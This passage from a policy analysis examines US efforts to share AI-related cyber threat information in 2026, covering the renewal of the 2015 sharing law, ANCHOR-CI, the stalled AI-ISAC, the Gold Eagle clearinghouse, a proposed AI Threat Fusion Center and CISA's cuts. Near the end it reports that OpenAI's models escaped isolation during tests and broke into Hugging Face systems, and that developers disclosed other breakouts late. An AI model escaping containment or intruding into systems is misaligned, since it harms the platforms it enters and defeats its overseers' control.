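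The most likely route to a long renewal is the annual defense bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will accept a long extension only with new limits on CISA, which he accuses of threatening free speech. The Trump administration wants a simple renewal, as do 35 business groups, which argued in November that AI shortens the time defenders have between the discovery of a flaw and an attack.

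An unnamed congressional staffer quoted by CNAS guessed that the law's expiry would cut the flow of cyber threat information by 80 to 90 percent. CNAS gives no measurements from the two lapses to test this guess. One of the CNAS paper's three authors also runs a threat-sharing organization. Some sharing would continue under existing contracts, such as those between FS-ISAC and its members. An AI-ISAC would have no such contracts, and its founders would have to write them without knowing whether the law would still be in force in a few months.

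### What CIPAC did and what replaced it

Companies also lost a private place to talk to the government when DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. For nearly two decades, infrastructure owners and federal officials had used CIPAC to discuss threats in closed meetings. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings, but CIPAC was exempt.

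Some industries then withheld information. The oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored legal protections, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress that CIPAC's liability protections had been critical to open discussion, CyberScoop reported.

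On July 1, 2026, DHS set up a successor to CIPAC, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It restores the closed meetings, but it is unclear whether it restores the protection from liability. FDD says that ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's "legal protections", but the only one FDD describes is the exemption from open-meeting requirements. Before the launch, Cybersecurity Dive had called protection from liability one of the biggest unresolved issues, because executives had relied on CIPAC's version to speak candidly. If ANCHOR-CI has no such protection, companies at its meetings would be protected only for information that the 2015 law covers.

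ANCHOR-CI also gives the government more control over who attends. Industries used to choose their own representatives, but CISA's director now has the final say. FDD thinks this could help CISA bring people together faster in an emergency, but that CISA could lose companies' trust if it does not explain its choices.

*CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes a type of ANCHOR-CI council for industries that span several sectors or do not fit the traditional ones. This type could suit AI developers, and CISA could presumably create one for AI without waiting for anyone to designate a new sector. Developers, banks and utilities could use the council to agree on how an AI-ISAC should work, but they would still need another channel for urgent warnings because the councils exist to advise DHS and coordinate plans.

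## How far the government has got and whether Gold Eagle does the same job

By early December 2026, more than 16 months after the AI Action Plan, the government had neither launched an AI-ISAC nor said it had dropped the idea. In the meantime, it had set up Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led clearinghouse that uses AI to find software flaws and coordinates efforts to patch them.

### The February 2026 memo

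Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, gave the fullest public account of the AI-ISAC's progress at an industry event in Washington on February 3, 2026. He told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was "working its way through", Nextgov reported. Officials were considering "a couple of different options", and he knew of no launch date. He said that finding the right balance between government and industry leadership mattered most, which suggests that the plan for the center to be "led by DHS" was open to change.

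Andersen also talked about duplication, but two outlets reported his concern differently. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he wanted to get the center right so that companies would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later. CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* describes the danger as a government body running alongside industry's efforts without coordinating with them. The Frontier Model Forum's members had been sharing information for almost a year by then, so there was already an industry effort that a government center might duplicate.

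Cybersecurity Dive described the planned center as an ISAC "for the AI industry" that would probably help AI companies share threat information with each other and brief the government, which could then alert infrastructure operators. This is much closer to a developers' center than the plan's wording was. But the description is the outlet's, not a quotation from Andersen or the memo, so it is weak evidence of what officials had decided.

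No official appears to have mentioned the AI-ISAC by name in public since that day.

### How Gold Eagle finds and fixes flaws

By the spring of 2026, AI models had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that companies and governments began a "scramble" to patch the flaws before attackers found them (Mayer Brown, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026). President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily.

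On July 14 the White House announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* gives the best account of how it works, based on a press call with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and a senior White House official.

Suppose an AI company offers to scan a free software library that many water utilities use in their pump controllers. Gold Eagle first checks that nobody else is already scanning it. If the company's model finds a flaw, the company reports it through an intake platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped to build. Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real, since models can raise false alarms. A team of engineers from industry and government then ranks the flaw against the others, presumably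 near the top if it could stop pumps in a thousand towns, and works on a fix.

Getting the patch to the utilities is the last step and may be the hardest. In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to tell the affected companies about flaws without leaks, because a leaked list of unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker. The utilities would still have to install the patch themselves, and Mayer Brown points out that many system owners have few resources for this.

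The government has published little about who takes part. The White House (2026) credited "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" in its launch statement but did not name any. Cairncross would not say which developers had joined, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The senior official did say Gold Eagle would use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

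Mayer Brown's lawyers listed other gaps at the end of July. The White House had not explained how Gold Eagle chooses which software to test, or how long participants keep a finding among themselves. It had not said whether a software company may warn its own customers during that time, or whether anyone has to write or install a patch. It was also unclear what would happen to CISA's work publishing vulnerabilities.

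CISA used to have the central role in identifying exploitable flaws and warning about them. Before Trump signed the order, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* described a draft that made CISA one of the agencies assisting the Treasury, and the final text did the same. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the order shows signs of a dispute within the administration over which agencies would lead which work, and warns that the dispute could undermine the results.

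### What Gold Eagle leaves undone

The AI Action Plan called for agencies to use existing channels for vulnerabilities and a new center for threats. A year later, the White House had instead built a new channel for vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle, while threats still go through the old channels. Gold Eagle also deals mainly with flaws that AI finds, rather than the flaws in AI that the plan focused on.

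Gold Eagle covers part of what people expected from an AI-ISAC. It brings AI companies, infrastructure operators and security agencies from many sectors into one program, and it should get urgent fixes to them. The White House also promises "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information". If "threat information" came to include reports about attackers, Gold Eagle could grow into something like an AI-ISAC, but that would go beyond section 2(d) of the order, which covers only software vulnerabilities and their patches.

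Gold Eagle's ideal case is a flaw that no attacker has noticed, which a patch can close for everyone who installs it. An ISAC usually deals with an attack that has already happened, and its warning stays useful as long as the attacker keeps using the same methods.

The two jobs also require different handling of secrets. Gold Eagle has to limit knowledge of a flaw to a few people until a patch is ready, while an ISAC tries to get a warning within minutes to every member allowed to see it. One organization could do both but would need two sets of rules.

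Gold Eagle is least suited to attacks on AI systems. It would cover a flaw in the ordinary software that runs a model, but it is much less clear that a jailbreak counts as a "software vulnerability", and a software patch cannot repair a poisoned model. Of the three invented cases, Gold Eagle could do nothing about the phishing accounts, and it could help with the poisoned forecast or the copied model only if the attacker had got in through a software flaw.

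Gold Eagle would therefore be a poor substitute for an AI-ISAC, but it makes one harder to justify politically. Officials can point to a working program that joins AI companies with infrastructure operators, and the same companies may not want to send staff to a second one. Like any future AI-ISAC, Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 information-sharing law. The senior official said the program would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

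### The proposal for a fusion center

Neither Gold Eagle nor an ordinary ISAC is built to handle classified intelligence. Rebecca Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center that would handle it. Hersman, a researcher at GovAI, used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. She published the proposal on July 15, the day after the White House announced Gold Eagle.

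Hersman starts with a dispute from the month before. On June 12 the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking, and Fable, a version with safeguards. Anthropic disputed the reason, which it described as a narrow jailbreak, and restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up rules as they went along because they did not have the same facts.

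Companies and the government would share information with each other through the fusion center. A lab might notice that an account keeps asking worrying questions about a pathogen, and an intelligence agency might know that the account's owner works for a foreign weapons program, but neither could judge the danger alone. Hersman wants companies to report suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and outputs, what their models can do, and signs that foreign actors are targeting them. Companies would withhold proprietary information and logs that identify users. The government would provide intelligence and run classified tests of the companies' models.

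A small core of experts with security clearances would staff the center. Others would rotate in from companies and agencies, somewhat as members of the National Guard and Reserve do, and the two sides would share the cost. Most people at AI companies would get summaries classified at a lower level instead of the secret material itself, partly because many are not US citizens.

Hersman models her proposed center on the National Counterterrorism Center, where agencies pool what they know about terrorists. Like that center, hers would need legal limits on the use of information about Americans. She would keep it out of foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement, and would bar regulators from using companies' reports to punish them.

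Hersman also points to export-control law, which restricts sharing information that could help someone build a weapon. This is less of an obstacle for ordinary cyber warnings, but a lab might break the law by reporting a dangerous answer from its model, so staying silent can be safer. She thinks Congress may have to change the rules.

| | AI-ISAC | Gold Eagle | AI Threat Fusion Center |
|---|---|---|---|
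| Purpose | Share intelligence about AI-security threats | Find software flaws with AI and get them patched | Combine companies' reports with classified intelligence about dangerous misuse |
| Lead | DHS in the plan; officials later discussed the balance with industry | Treasury | Undecided, with companies sharing in its governance |
| Members | Undecided | AI companies, software makers and infrastructure operators that volunteer | Frontier developers and national security agencies |
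| Information | Attackers' methods and traces, and incidents | Unpatched flaws and their patches | Suspicious users, risky prompts and outputs, intelligence |
| Status | No decision announced | Operating since July 2026 | Proposed in July 2026 |

Hersman would begin with biological risks, where her case is strongest because attacks are rare, the evidence is sensitive, and no established channel connects companies with the government. The need is less obvious for cyber threats, because ISACs already exist and the June order directs the NSA and other agencies to set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. She wants the fusion center to work closely with ISACs without duplicating them. Because few people could see its material, the center would depend on bodies like ISACs to reach a hospital or a water utility.

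### The White House task force

The White House took another approach to AI incident reporting on October 4, when Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for AI. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that it will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups.

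The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, it commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks in three areas, one of them cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). EconoTimes reported that the task force also set up subcommittees, including one to coordinate with infrastructure operators and another for incident reporting and response. An AI-ISAC would do much of the same work, but because the task force has a deadline, it can only recommend or design a permanent channel for warnings.

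On November 12 the task force discussed how to get operators to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks "without fear of legal consequences". The Reuters report, carried by the Express Tribune as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), relies on a statement from the administration. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead and the task force's vice chair, described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Reuters reported no decision on either subject and no discussion of an AI-ISAC.

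The government had recent reasons to ask developers for more. In July, OpenAI's models escaped isolation during internal tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. Reuters reported that some became public only because independent researchers had found them. An AI-ISAC could have spread warnings about these incidents only if the developers had reported them promptly.

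Officials have both encouraged and threatened AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that, at the time of the October meeting, the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Such threats could discourage the voluntary sharing that an ISAC depends on.

CISA, which would normally deal with infrastructure operators, has been missing from the task force's public work. Geller (2026) reported on November 2, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that experts warned the task force could have trouble working with those operators without the agency. CISA may be contributing in private, but an unannounced role does not help an operator that has just found an attack know whom to call.

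### CISA's reduced capacity

Axios reported in spring 2026 that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025. Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to $707 million more and up to 766 full-time jobs. The agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and it did not get early access to Mythos when other agencies did.

CISA has since begun to rebuild. Its leaders planned to hire more than 300 people for essential jobs, and in September MeriTalk reported that at least 250 candidates had tentative offers and were waiting for security clearances and other final steps. These hires would replace only some of the staff CISA lost, and they would need time to build relationships with companies. Axios quotes an industry source who says the cuts have made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with.

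That complaint matters for an AI-ISAC led by DHS, which would need staff who can judge a report about a poisoned model and companies that trust those staff enough to send it. DHS could hand the work to another agency, but that might weaken companies' legal protection. Some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts, so new hires alone might not be enough.

CISA's plans are also unsettled. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency outlined a yearlong review of its services in October. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, as director. *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026) reports that LoSapio avoided questions about those subjects at his confirmation hearing on November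 19.

CISA's weakness is a stronger argument against a DHS-run center than against having an AI-ISAC at all. If companies ran the center and paid for the analysts, as the banks do at FS-ISAC, CISA might need to supply only a few liaisons and the government's own warnings.
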